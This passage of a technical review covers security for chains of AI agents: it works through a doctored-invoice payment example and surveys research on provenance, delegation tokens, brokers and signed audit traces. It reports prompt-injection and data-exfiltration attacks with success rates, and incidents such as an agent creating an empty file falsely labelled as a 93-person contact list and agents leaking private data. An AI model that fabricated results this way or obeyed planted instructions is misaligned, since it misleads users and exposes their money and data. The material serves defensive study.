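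The system can catch some of these errors by comparing the final result with the original request. In the invoice example, Dana asked for a payment of $1,240, so ordinary code could stop a payment of $40,000 or $12,400. The comparison has to happen before the money is sent, since undoing a bank transfer is much harder than restoring a file. It can't catch errors in details Dana didn't specify. She didn't give an account number, so a thief's number wouldn't contradict her request. A language model could compare vaguer requests with their results, but if it reads the same poisoned PDF, it may make the same mistake.

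### The list of 93 people

A mistake becomes harder to correct once agents store it. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment by AI Digest in which agents from several companies share chats and files. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet found no list, but instead of saying so, it created an empty file and named it as an export of the 93-person mailing list.

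From then on, agents that came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them there wasn't one. Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox. Each had spent more than eight hours on the search by the time a person stopped it.

The empty file did more damage than the original claim. When someone makes a claim in a chat, others can question the speaker, but the file's name contained the claim with no sign of where it came from. One case can't show how common this is, and the models are now more than a year old. Reid and colleagues point out that existing tests don't measure the problem well either, because they record how readily a model adopts a wrong answer but not how hard the model is to correct afterwards.

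The natural remedy is a provenance label that records who created a file and on what evidence. The label "created by Claude Sonnet, no source" would have distinguished the empty file from a real export. Software outside the model should write the label, because an agent that invents a list can invent a source for it too.

Even an accurate label doesn't help if the model draws the wrong conclusion from it. During the Discord experiment, Flux saw its own earlier messages, correctly marked with its user ID, and thought a second copy of itself had written them. It began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy. Labels also become less precise when an agent summarises several documents, because one sentence may draw on all of them. A label that correctly traces a bank account number to a supplier's PDF doesn't show that the number is right.

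### Agents that check each other

A firm might add a second reader, B2, and pay an invoice only if B and B2 report the same details. This works best if the readers make different mistakes. Reid and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models from public leaderboards and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For comparison, two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

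The 60% figure applies only to cases where both models fail, so it isn't the share of all errors that a second reader misses. Suppose B misreads 50 invoices and B2 also misreads 10 of those. If they agree on 60% of the 10, the firm pays 6 wrongly and catches the other 44. The second reader is still well worth having, but the figure doesn't measure how often both models fail. Shared blind spots could make that common on difficult invoices, and an attacker could make it more common by writing a document that misleads both readers.

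Using models from different companies should reduce shared mistakes, but the agents in the AI Village already came from different companies and the false list spread anyway. Agents that can see one another's answers also tend to conform. Developers train models to be agreeable to users, and Reid and colleagues cite work by Weng and colleagues that found substantial conformity across leading models. As more agents repeat an answer, the pressure on the rest to agree grows. Hiding the other answers from each agent until it has given its own is a simple precaution, but it doesn't prevent mistakes that the models make independently.

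A check can also fail because both agents rely on the same evidence. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the story. To confirm their view, they asked the owner through that Discord account, and he replied that he was still himself, but an impostor controlling the account would have said the same. The agents treated their agreement as useful redundancy, although both were trusting the account that had allegedly been taken over.

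A phone call to the owner would have fixed this, but replacing Mira with another company's model wouldn't have if the new model had also asked on Discord.

### Private information

Private information spreads more easily than a false instruction because the receiver only has to read what the sender includes, not believe or obey it. When information that an agent handles for one principal appears in work for another, Reid and colleagues call it context leakage. They say it happens because developers train most models to talk with one person at a time, so the models don't reliably track who may see what, and because free text makes it easy to include too much.

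In tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues, models leaked private details in roughly 40% of summaries of meetings with several participants, despite explicit privacy instructions. Yang and colleagues found that models became worse at withholding information as conversations grew longer, so a short test may understate the risk for an agent that runs all week.

The Discord experiment shows how weak a model's own judgement can be. An agent called Jarvis managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted fictional personal data. When somebody without permission asked for the Social Security number in an email, Jarvis refused. But when asked for the full email, it overlooked the sensitive data inside and handed over the number along with bank and medical details.

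Attackers can also make a chain of agents collect and send out private data. Triedman and colleagues tested this on Crew AI by planting text with instructions to build a profile of the user and send it to the attacker. The attack succeeded in 3% to 65% of runs, depending on the models and on whether the text was in a local file or on a web page.

The simplest defence is to give each agent only the information its next step needs, and to keep work for different people in separate contexts. Reid and colleagues also suggest placeholders. In the invoice example, A could pass along a reference to the supplier's bank details without seeing the account number, and ordinary code would check that the recipient may have the number before filling it in. Placeholders work well for account numbers and addresses, but less well for a sentence in an email explaining that a payment is late because Dana has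 been ill, since somebody first has to recognise that sentence as private.

### When the reviewer is compromised

Forms, labels and second readers make a false message less likely to get through, but a chain also needs protection for when one does. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested a chain in which an attacker already controlled the agent responsible for approving actions. A supervisor sent each task to a researcher, then to a reviewer and finally to an executor, which could change a database of email records. Of the 60 tasks, 24 were unsafe.

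In the first attack, Safin and colleagues replaced the reviewer with a routine that forged approvals. Without further protection, the executor carried out every unsafe task. The researchers then added two checks before execution, one requiring a signed, single-use token tied to the task and the other comparing the action with a separate policy on what the system may do to which data. The forged approvals continued, but the executor carried out no unsafe actions.

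The researchers also tested each check separately against an attacker who had the signing key. The policy alone stopped every unsafe action, but the token alone stopped none because the attacker could sign his own approvals. A signature can still keep out forgers who lack the key, but it shows only that the key's holder approved an action. The policy determines whether anyone may approve it.

The first policy was almost certain to get a perfect score if the code worked, because it used the same "safe" and "unsafe" labels that the researchers used for scoring. They repeated the test with a handwritten list of permitted actions that didn't use those labels, and again nothing unsafe got through. But the same team wrote both the list and the tasks, so the experiment is better evidence that a separate check keeps working after a reviewer fails than that a firm will write the right policy.

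A second attack put a forged approval in a document and left the real reviewer, a Gemma 4 model, in place. The reviewer approved none of the unsafe tasks, even without the extra checks, but it also rejected about half of the legitimate tasks because it treated the forged approval as a warning sign. An attack can therefore block much of the legitimate work without ever triggering a harmful action.

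Safin and colleagues then added an agent that removed claims of prior approval before the reviewer saw them. The share of tasks wrongly rejected fell from 49% to 7%. The reviewer now approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy check stopped those. The forged approvals were easy to spot, and a subtler attack would probably be harder to remove.

The policy check examines only the proposed action and the data it affects, so planted text can't make it approve an action that breaks its rules. For the same reason, it can't detect an error within the limits it enforces, such as a payment of $1,420 that resulted from B swapping two digits. To stop that payment, the check would also need the amount Dana had approved for invoice 118.

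## Narrowing authority at each handoff

A check on C's payment is only as good as its information about what Dana approved. The credentials can carry that information along the chain, with each agent receiving a weaker credential than the one before it had. Security engineers call this attenuation, which means that authority can stay the same or shrink at each handoff but can't grow.

Formally, let S₀ be the set of actions Dana may order, S₁ the set A may carry out for her, S₂ the set for the agent A calls, and so on. Attenuation requires Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ at every hop i. Muruaga describes each set by four parts: the resources an agent may touch (R), the types of action it may take (T), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it may not take (X). When an agent with scope S calls one whose role has scope S′, the second agent gets

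S ⊓ S′ = (R ∩ R′, T ∩ T′, D ∩ D′, X ∪ X′).

The permissions intersect and the prohibitions add up, so this is the intersection rule applied afresh at each hop.

Muruaga proves that, under this rule, an attacker who takes over an agent can reach no more than that agent's caller could. The proof also assumes that each agent inherits the record of what its caller has already spent, since a sub-agent could otherwise start with a fresh budget. But someone still has to choose smaller sets, because the rule allows Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ. A system that gives Dana's full rights to every agent, including the PDF reader B, satisfies it.

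### Who does the narrowing

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, propose a demanding standard for systems of this kind. They assume that an attacker controls everything an agent's model outputs, and then ask whether the agent can exceed the authority it received. (Both work for VotalAI, which sells software for this purpose.)

Under that assumption, only a policy enforcement point outside the model can hold C to a limit, and C must have no other way to reach the bank. If C keeps its old $50,000 credential alongside a new one for $1,240, the attacker will use the old one.

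The model can still propose limits. An attacker who controls A can make C's grant as broad as A's own, but no broader, because the software that issues grants enforces that limit.

### Trading one token for another

OAuth is the standard behind the "Allow" button that lets one app read another's calendar. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *RFC 8693*, extend it to chains through token exchange. Suppose A calls C with a token that names Dana as the subject and A as the actor, meaning the party acting for her. The exchange then works as follows:

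1. C sends A's token to the firm's token service, with proof of its own identity, the name of the bank and the scope it wants.
2. The token service checks the identities and the firm's policy.
3. It issues a new token for the bank that names Dana as the subject and C as the actor, with A nested inside as an earlier actor.
4. C presents the new token to the bank, which decides whether to pay.

The new token can have a narrower scope than the old one and can expire quickly, after one minute in the specification's example. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting scope and lifetime but don't require either. They leave the policy to whoever runs the token service, so a firm can record every handoff accurately without narrowing authority at any of them.

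The token service can also issue a token that names only Dana, which makes C indistinguishable from her. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, as opposed to delegation, where C keeps its own identity. Impersonation can limit C to Dana's rights as well as delegation can, but the bank can't apply a stricter rule to agents or tell afterwards that Dana didn't make the payment herself.

DataRobot's *Delegation chains, the confused deputy, and the protocols you actually deploy* overstates the nested record's value by presenting it as the way to avoid a confused deputy. The specification requires a service to base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. In the smart-lock attack, a search agent got the lock agent to open a door. A service that followed the standard couldn't have used the search agent's place in the chain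 as a reason to refuse. The token service could have refused at step 2, but only if someone had written a rule for it.

Token exchange also leaves gaps between companies. McGuinness (2026) points out in the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. A payments company might therefore receive Dana's name in a form that its software doesn't process.

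### What a fresh token erases

DataRobot makes a stronger case about a common shortcut, in which C requests a new token in its own name instead of exchanging A's. The bank then receives a valid token for C, applies C's $50,000 limit and has no record of Dana to check. Even a careful developer might build it this way, because invoice 118 gets paid either way and the shortcut takes less code. The difference appears when somebody requests $40,000, which C's limit allows, or when an auditor wants to know who ordered a payment.

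An O'Reilly article describes two more shortcuts. Agents may forward the original token, which gives B all of Dana's rights when B only needs to read a PDF, or they may call each other with no token at all. The article gives no figures, and its writer is developing a token format to fix the problem.

Authentication between agents and tools, a related problem, is often missing or flawed. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by H. Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, over 40% of which exposed tools without any authentication. All 119 of the OAuth servers they tested had at least one authentication flaw. Some of these servers may offer nothing worth protecting, but many operators could evidently improve security by using existing standards properly.

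### Limits that holders can add but not remove

With token exchange, an agent has to contact the token service at every hop. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) introduces a token whose holder can narrow its permissions without contacting the service. The token relies on an HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the key.

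Suppose the bank has a secret key K and issues a token with a random identifier N. Its code is

s₀ = HMAC(K, N).

To narrow the token, a holder adds a condition, called a caveat, and uses the current code as the key for the next one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "at most $2,000")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "only supplier 4471").

The holder then passes on N, both caveats and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. When someone presents the token, the bank starts from K, recomputes the sequence and compares the result with s₂. A recipient who deletes the supplier caveat would need s₁ to make the codes match, and can't derive it from s₂. Adding "at most $40,000" doesn't raise the limit, because every caveat must hold, including the $2,000 one.

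A caveat can also require proof from another service. The bank doesn't know which suppliers Dana's employer has registered, but a caveat could require fresh confirmation from the employer's register that the supplier is listed. Birgisson and colleagues consider these third-party caveats their main innovation.

But only the bank can check the token, because only the bank has K. Biscuit, a later design described in Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021), instead uses public-key signatures, which anyone with the issuer's public key can verify. It also provides a logic language for writing the limits. Developers who use macaroons have to invent their own way to encode and test caveats, and Madden (2024), in a talk, lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them.

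Macaroons and Biscuit suit agent chains that run between companies, where no token service covers both sides. Within one company, token exchange has an advantage because the company can apply its policy and keep a record at each handoff. If agent A narrows a macaroon for agent B without contacting a token service, the company may never learn of it.

### Theft, expiry and paying only once

Hackage's *Auth Biscuit* documentation explains that a Biscuit is a bearer token, so anyone who gets hold of it can use it. To make theft less useful, an issuer can bind a token to a cryptographic key that only C has, and C then proves it has the key with each call. Dantuluri and Sundi name two standards for this, mutual TLS and DPoP. In their test, a stolen token still worked when the thief could also present the victim's identity, so the defense depends on how well the firm protects that identity. Binding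 doesn't help when an attacker tricks C, because C presents its own token with its own key.

Binding does solve a problem with attenuation. A can't pass on payment authority it doesn't have, yet the O'Reilly article argues that only the agent that reaches the bank should have banking rights. The issuer could give A a grant that only C can present to the bank. A could then order a payment within Dana's limits but couldn't make one itself.

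A short token lifetime gives a thief or a confused agent less time to do damage. Macaroons take so little computation to create that Birgisson and colleagues suggest they could last only seconds. But shorter lifetimes mean more renewals. If invoice 118 waits an hour for a manager's signature, a ten-minute token expires and A has to ask for another.

Limiting C to one payment is harder than limiting the amount. A token doesn't change when C uses it, and a copy is as valid as the original, so the bank or the policy enforcement point has to record that the payment has happened. Attenuation doesn't enforce this limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, each of which may also buy one. Both stay within the authority they received, but together they buy two. A shared record can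 prevent this if each agent has to reserve the item before buying it, and if checking for an existing reservation and making a new one happen in one indivisible step. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that makes such a reservation before issuing a single-use credential.

Retries cause the same problem. If the bank's reply gets lost, C can't tell whether the payment went through. Ordinary software repeats the request with the same identifier so the bank can recognise a duplicate. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may replan after a timeout and change the request, for instance by splitting $1,240 into two payments of $620. The firm would do better to attach the reservation to invoice 118, so that the reservation covers whatever request C writes.

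### Invoice 118 with narrower tokens

With these pieces in place, the authority behind invoice 118 might look like this:

| Holder | Permitted action | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | Order payments to registered suppliers | $2,000 per payment |
| A | Request payments for Dana and have invoices read | Dana's limits |
| B | Read invoice 118 | No other file, no payments |
| C | Pay one named supplier | $1,240, once, within ten minutes |

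The thief's order for $40,000 now fails by every route. If B sends it straight to C, it fails because B has no payment authority to pass on. If B gets A to request the payment, the token service refuses because A's own limit is $2,000. C can't send the money on its own because its token covers only $1,240. The same token stops an honest mistake, such as paying $1,420, provided the token's amount came from Dana's request and not from B's reading.

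Suppose a fraudster gets his company onto the supplier register and alters invoice 118 to name it as the payee, leaving the amount at $1,240. Dana gave the invoice number and the amount, but not the payee. B reads the payee correctly from the PDF, and A requests a token for that supplier. The token service issues it because the company is on the register and the amount is within Dana's limit. C pays the company once, within ten minutes. Nobody has exceeded their authority. C's token is narrow, but its payee came from the fraudster's document. A purchase order could expose the fraud by showing that nobody had ordered anything from the company, which narrowing authority cannot do.

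The limits must also be preserved when they are translated into terms the bank recognises. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user lets an agent send a summary to Alice, and the system records this correctly but then issues a credential for sending mail in general. The credential is genuine, so the mail service would also deliver a message to Bob. To avoid this, Zhou and Zhang require that the effects the credentials and checks actually allow be a subset of those the policy permits. If the bank recognises only "may make payments", C's limits on supplier, amount and number of uses are lost. The firm would then have to keep the bank credential away from C and check each payment before sending it on.

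### Four frameworks and a broker

Dantuluri and Sundi set out to measure how much of this protection existing software provides. They consider four threats:

- a confused deputy;
- theft and reuse of a token;
- injected text that gets an agent to acquire or use permissions beyond its task;
- a compromised sub-agent with more authority than its task needs.

They derive eight requirements from these. A system must trace each agent's authority back to a person, narrow it at every handoff, bind credentials to their holders, keep them short-lived, replace keys automatically, withdraw authority promptly, keep a complete and tamper-evident log, and make every access decision outside the model. They regard the last as crucial because a hijacked model that controls access will grant it.

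Dantuluri and Sundi then examined the default settings of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and MCP's authorisation rules. They ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of a language model. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code, and for MCP they read the specification. The three frameworks met none of the eight requirements. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of them claims to be an authorisation system, so the result means that developers have to add the protection themselves. MCP provided short-lived credentials and partly met several other requirements, but it had no way to narrow authority from one agent to the next. The paper gives MCP different ratings in its two tables for key replacement, withdrawal and logging, so the individual ratings are rough.

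No single standard met all eight requirements either, so Dantuluri and Sundi combined several in a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. At each handoff, the broker issues a new short-lived token that has narrower permissions and is bound to the receiving agent. It then checks every tool call against that token. They tested it in a simulated company with 8,100 possible actions, each a pairing of a tool with a resource. Across 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions with the usual shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its design, accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens and took about 2.6 millionths of a second per decision.

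The drop from 8,100 to 1.5 is less impressive than it sounds, because Dantuluri and Sundi chose the size of the simulated company, and 1.5 is just the average size of the sub-tasks in their scenarios. The test confirms that the broker enforces the limits it receives, but it can't show how narrow those limits would be at a real firm. The test didn't use a language model, and Dantuluri and Sundi haven't yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks. Even at a real firm, though, the broker would make an agent's reach depend on the size of its task rather than the size of the company's systems.

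They also report that the broker "blocked" the confused deputy, though "contained" would have been more accurate. They define that threat in the usual way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The doctored invoice comes very close to that description, yet the broker would allow the payment because it only compares the tool and the resource with the token, and a payment to the named supplier matches. The attack it did block reached outside the delegated task.

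### Forbidden combinations

Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* describes a system that narrows authority at each handoff and also records what the agents have done during a session, so that it can forbid combinations of actions that narrowing alone would let through. For example, it may allow an agent to read confidential files or send outside mail, but not both in the same session.

Muruaga tested the system by assuming that the attack on the model had already worked and inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate call. The results therefore don't depend on whether the model would have resisted the attack. On the AgentDojo benchmark, attempts to send data or money out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the system, depending on the type of task, and never with it. The success rate of attempts to destroy data fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, largely because the system also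 checked each action against a task description the user had declared at the start.

When tested on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 prepared attacks, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4% of the 510 attempts to do direct harm. The attacks that got through were single actions within the agent's permissions, and stopping them would require checking details such as the payee. Blocking every theft also depended on a complete list of forbidden pairs. When Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% of the thefts succeeded.

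A firm could forbid agents to read an outside document and then make a payment, but paying an invoice requires both. Muruaga allows a forbidden pair of actions when the declared task explicitly includes both. Dana's task would need that exception, which would let the doctored invoice through along with the real ones.

The protection also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, that share fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving them. In the banking tasks, it fell from 68.8% to 50.0% with refusal and to 58.8% with simulated approval. All these results come from synthetic benchmarks that Muruaga configured himself, so the drop at a real firm could well be different.

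### Writing the first grant

The broker and Muruaga's system both start from a grant that somebody has already written. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how to write that grant. It proposes three tokens. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The third is a delegation token, signed by the user, that links the other two, states what the agent may do and gives an expiry date. An outside service could then verify that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent acts for and within what limits. Muruaga treats this as a complement to his own work, which narrows such a grant as it passes down the chain.

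Most people would rather describe permissions in ordinary language, but South and colleagues consider that too ambiguous to enforce. They suggest that a language model translate the description into structured rules, which the user then reviews. In their example, a user allows access to the directories about "projectAlpha" but not to folders with financial data, and the model produces rules that exclude "financials2023". The rules still apply if somebody later tricks the agent, but so would any mistake in the translation, and the user would have to notice that a folder was missing from the rules. South and colleagues leave the reliability of such translations to future work.

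One recommendation is to limit which resources an agent can use before limiting which tasks it can perform, because a firm can list its files and accounts but can't easily reduce "draft a financial report" to a set of operations. This makes the rules practical to enforce, but a list of approved accounts doesn't prevent an agent from paying one of them for a bad reason.

### When nobody knows what a task will need

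The main objection to narrow grants is that somebody has to know in advance what a task involves, and people use agents partly to avoid working that out. Suppose invoice 118 refers to a credit note in a shared mailbox, which reduces the correct payment to $1,190. B can't open the mailbox, and C's token is for $1,240, so the agents can only stop or pay the wrong amount. After enough of these interruptions, the firm will be tempted to grant broad permissions just in case, which brings back the $50,000 limit.

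Zhou and Zhang recognise the problem and suggest separating exploration from action. The agent first explores with limited permission, then plans from what it finds and asks separately for any extra authority. Finding out what a task needs often takes less authority than carrying it out. For example, B could search the mailbox for messages from one supplier, and A could then ask Dana to approve $1,190. This access would let a compromised B read more private correspondence, but B would still be unable to pay anyone.

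They also suggest that, before asking for more authority, an agent should look for a different plan that does the job well enough within its current grant. If G is that grant and P(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, the plan must satisfy P(π) ⊆ G. For example, an agent might prepare a report from approved records on the firm's own computers, or send a larger set of data to an outside analysis service. The outside plan may need every permission it requests, even though the task could be done with fewer. A system that only trims the permissions of a chosen plan would not detect this excess.

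An agent can use information it finds during a task to choose among the actions it is permitted to take, but that information shouldn't expand its permissions. In Zhou and Zhang's example, if the user has allowed a message to Alice, the agent may get her address from a trusted directory, but an instruction in a document to copy in Bob can't make him a permitted recipient. Similarly, C can use the supplier register to determine which account to pay, but a note in the PDF can't raise C's limit.

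Requests for more authority still go to a person, and South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", where users approve everything without reading it. They suggest using fixed rules for common cases and asking the user only about rare or sensitive ones. Zhou and Zhang propose letting one approval cover all the calls that carry out the same decision, so Dana could approve the $1,190 payment and the matching ledger entry together. This should work well for invoices, because most are alike. It will work less well for an agent that investigates a computer failure, where each step depends on the last and exceptions may make up most of the job. The firm then has to accept either frequent interruptions or a broader grant of authority from the start.

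## Tracing, attributing and revoking delegated actions

Suppose C has paid invoice 118 into a thief's account. Dana's employer needs to know which agent caused the payment, whose authority C was using, and whether it can withdraw that authority before C sends more money. B may have caused the payment by repeating the thief's account number, even though the bank acted on C's credential and C acted in Dana's name. Replacing B leaves C's credential working, so another bad instruction can still reach C by a different route. If the firm cancels the credential instead, the payments stop, but B will still repeat whatever the next PDF contains.

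### Which agent caused the outcome

Each agent usually keeps its own log. B's log holds the PDF and the details B extracted, A's holds B's reply and the call to C, and C's holds a request and a transfer. An investigator can join the logs only if all three agents recorded the same task identifier. If C belongs to a payments company, the investigator has to ask that company for C's log. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary of joint guidance on agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies in the United States and Canada suggest merging the separate logs into one readable log for the whole system, including tool use and the models' written reasoning.

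Even a complete log may not show which agent was at fault. The obvious test is whether the payment would still have gone wrong if one particular agent had acted correctly. Suppose page two of an invoice says that half the goods will arrive later. B returns the three details A asked for but omits the note, A doesn't ask about delivery, and C doesn't check the warehouse record. Any one of them could have prevented the overpayment, so all three are at fault under this test. Now suppose C needs one approval and two agents each wrongly send one. Correcting only one of them would still leave C with an approval, so neither is at fault under the test. Neither case has a single decisive step, so the firm would do better to add a rule, such as "no payment without a delivery record", than to look for one agent to blame.

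The test is also hard to run. The same model can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident difficult to reproduce, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, an account of a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An investigator might rerun the chain twenty times with B's original reply and see the bad payment in fifteen runs, then rerun it twenty times with a corrected reply and see it in six. That would be good evidence that B's reply made the bad payment more likely, but it wouldn't settle what caused the payment that actually went out.

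### Whose authority it used

If all the firm's clerks share one payments agent with one service account, the bank's log shows the same name beside every transfer. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic news summary, relays an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. According to the article, the first thing to establish in any incident is whose credentials the agent used, and only later why. It also cites the company's own data, in which coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands in four weeks in response to about 132,000 requests, or nearly ten commands per request. The figure comes from a vendor, but any agent that works in a loop will produce many log entries per request, and each entry needs a link back to the request that started it.

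The agent also needs its own identity, and "C" is too imprecise. C may be a service that runs a hundred copies at once, and the firm may change its model or instructions while the credential stays the same. A useful record would identify the running copy, its model and instructions at the time, its owner, and the person it was working for. Participants in NIST's workshop recommended better governance of such non-human identities, and according to ExecutiveGov, the workshop report stresses detailed records of models, agents, identities and outside dependencies.

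None of this establishes what Dana ordered, since a payment can correctly carry her name even if she has never heard of the recipient. An investigator also needs her original request, in a form that no agent along the way could have altered.

### A system without an orchestrator

Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) built such a record in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, for the setting where tracing is hardest. In a hop-by-hop system, each agent receives a task, decides which part to do itself, and passes the rest to an agent it chooses, along with the results so far. The last agent sends the answer to the user. There is no agent A to divide the work, different organisations may run the agents, and nobody sees the whole path.

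The study assumes that an agent is malicious, either from the start or because prompt injection has taken it over. The malicious agent knows the other agents' names and advertised abilities, the user's task, and any results it receives. It can send any message and ignore or delay a task. It can't forge another agent's messages or see inside other agents, and if there are several malicious agents, they don't collude.

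Laws and colleagues tested 13 attacks on AgentNet, an existing research system, using four agents. They ran five trials of each of 20 tasks from HiddenBench, a benchmark that splits the necessary facts among the agents so that none can solve a task alone. In each trial, one agent chosen at random was malicious. The agents ran on either gpt-6.1-sol, a proprietary model, or Qwen3.8-27B, a weaker open-weight model. The table shows how much damage each attack did and how often the auditor described below included the malicious agent among its suspects.

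| What the malicious agent does | gpt-6.1-sol | Qwen3.8-27B | Named by the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a wrong answer | 100% of tasks fail | 100% | 100% |
| Tells another agent to return one | 86% | 91% | 99% |
| Passes on a false intermediate result | 46% | 86% | 83% |
| Rewrites the user's task | 100% | 100% | 100%, with one other |
| Alters the record of completed work | 43% | 56% | 100%, with one other |
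| Always picks the least capable agent | 3.7× input tokens | 1.6× | 92% |
| Keeps sending the task out and asking for it back | 3.5× | 2.3× | 100% |
| Pads the task with useless text | 7.7× | 1.5× | 100%, with one other |
| Declares itself coordinator | 5.8× | 4.1× | 100%, with one other |
| Asks one agent for its memories | 94% leaked | 55% | 100% |
| Asks every agent for its memories | 93% | 55% | 100% |
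| Asks an agent which model it uses | 66% | 52% | 100% |
| Asks an agent for its standing instructions | 1% | 33% | 100% |

The 100% failure rate covers only tasks that the system solved when no agent was malicious, and only runs in which the task reached the malicious agent. With gpt-6.1-sol, the task reached that agent in roughly seven runs out of ten. An agent that receives the task and answers falsely will make it fail, so the 46% failure rate for an agent that only inserts a false result partway through is more informative. In the other 54% of those runs, the honest agents still reached the right answer.

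The 7.7-fold increase was in the text the models read, while the amount they wrote fell slightly. The worst slowdown, 3.2-fold, occurred when a malicious agent in the Qwen group declared itself coordinator.

The 94% leak figure measures how closely the stolen text matched the past tasks that the victim's software had retrieved as relevant to the current one, not the share of everything the victim had stored. The memories were old benchmark problems, but the agents disclosed them because another agent asked. The system still answered 83% to 90% of tasks correctly, compared with 91% without an attack, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

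The stronger model, gpt-6.1-sol, leaked more than Qwen. Qwen declined the request for memories more often, while gpt-6.1-sol disclosed nearly everything relevant except its standing instructions. Laws and colleagues think it withheld those because its developer trained it to. If so, the training did not extend to protecting its memories.

### A trace that nobody can quietly edit

To make the path visible afterwards, Laws and colleagues have every agent sign what it passes on. The user first signs the task, a deadline and a list of agents allowed to work on it. At step i, agent Aᵢ then builds the message

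mᵢ = (task ID, time, i, deadline, Aᵢ, Aᵢ₊₁, work done, work left, allowed agents, H(mᵢ₋₁)).

The hash function H turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. In practice nobody can find two texts with the same fingerprint, so H(mᵢ₋₁) ties each message to the one before it. Aᵢ signs the fingerprint of mᵢ with its private key, adds the signature to the trace and sends the whole trace on. The next agent checks all the signatures and links, confirms that nobody has changed the user's conditions, and rejects late or repeated messages. These checks took negligible time compared with the calls to language models.

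The signatures settle some disputes. If B signs a message containing a thief's account number, B can't deny sending it, and no later agent can swap in another number under B's name. If B signs two different messages for the same step, the pair proves that B broke the rules. This catches an agent that sends the same job down two paths, but only after it has done so.

In other cases the auditor can only narrow the fault to two agents. If A complains that B's message carries an invalid signature, either B sent it that way or A is accusing B falsely. Nobody else saw the exchange, so the auditor blames the link between them. When a task disappears, it blames the link between the last agent known to have passed the task on and the agent that should have received it. Laws and colleagues suggest keeping a tally over many tasks, so that an agent that is repeatedly on blamed links eventually stands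 out.

A valid signature doesn't make a message true. Laws and colleagues describe the trace as a record of every action, but its messages contain only what each agent reported about its work. B's signature on "the PDF gives account 4471" isn't evidence about the PDF, because B would sign the same message whether it had misread the page or was lying. The proof also assumes that each public key belongs to the agent it names, so it offers no protection once an attacker has stolen B's key.

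### The auditor's 98%

Four of the 13 attacks changed the user's task or the record of earlier work. The next agent's checks exposed these immediately, leaving two suspects each time. The other nine attacks followed the protocol, so Laws and colleagues gave their traces to an auditor, a copy of gpt-6.1-sol instructed to find the malicious agent. Across all 13 attacks, the suspects included the malicious agent 98% of the time. A stricter score, which gives half credit for naming two agents, was 83%.

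The number doesn't show whether the auditor can detect an attack, because Laws and colleagues told it that exactly one agent was malicious and that it must name one even if none stood out. Picking one of the four agents at random would have been right a quarter of the time. The test also included no traces without an attack, so it can't measure the rate of false alarms. Laws and colleagues defend the design by arguing that a user would call the auditor only when something looked wrong. That is reasonable for a wrong answer or a huge bill. The argument is weaker for stolen memories, where nothing looks wrong, and for honest mistakes, where an auditor told to name a malicious agent will accuse an innocent one.

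The wording of the auditor's instructions also mattered a great deal. On seven of the attacks, the auditor was right 96% of the time, compared with 64% for a version adapted from an older benchmark. With the older wording, the auditor was asked who was responsible for the wrong solution, which doesn't fit an attack where one agent steals another's memories but lets the task succeed. The score for that attack rose from 14% to 100% under the new wording. Much of the improvement probably came from telling the auditor what kinds of harm to look for.

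The auditor did worst, at 83%, on a false intermediate result, the attack most like invoice 118 and most like an honest error.

These results come from one benchmark with four agents, chains of about three steps and two models, and only one model was used as the auditor. None of the 13 attacks included text aimed at the auditor, although the auditor reads what the attacker writes. If two agents collude, an auditor that must name a single culprit will miss at least one of them. The signed trace is the stronger part of the work because it gives human or model investigators a record that no single agent can rewrite.

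### Withdrawing authority down a chain

Knowing which agent to stop is of little use if the firm can't stop it quickly. Revocation means withdrawing a grant of authority before it expires. In a chain it should also end every grant derived from that one, so if Dana withdraws what she gave A, C's token for $1,240 should stop working as well. This takes several steps:

1. The token service marks A's grant as withdrawn and refuses to issue or renew anything based on it.
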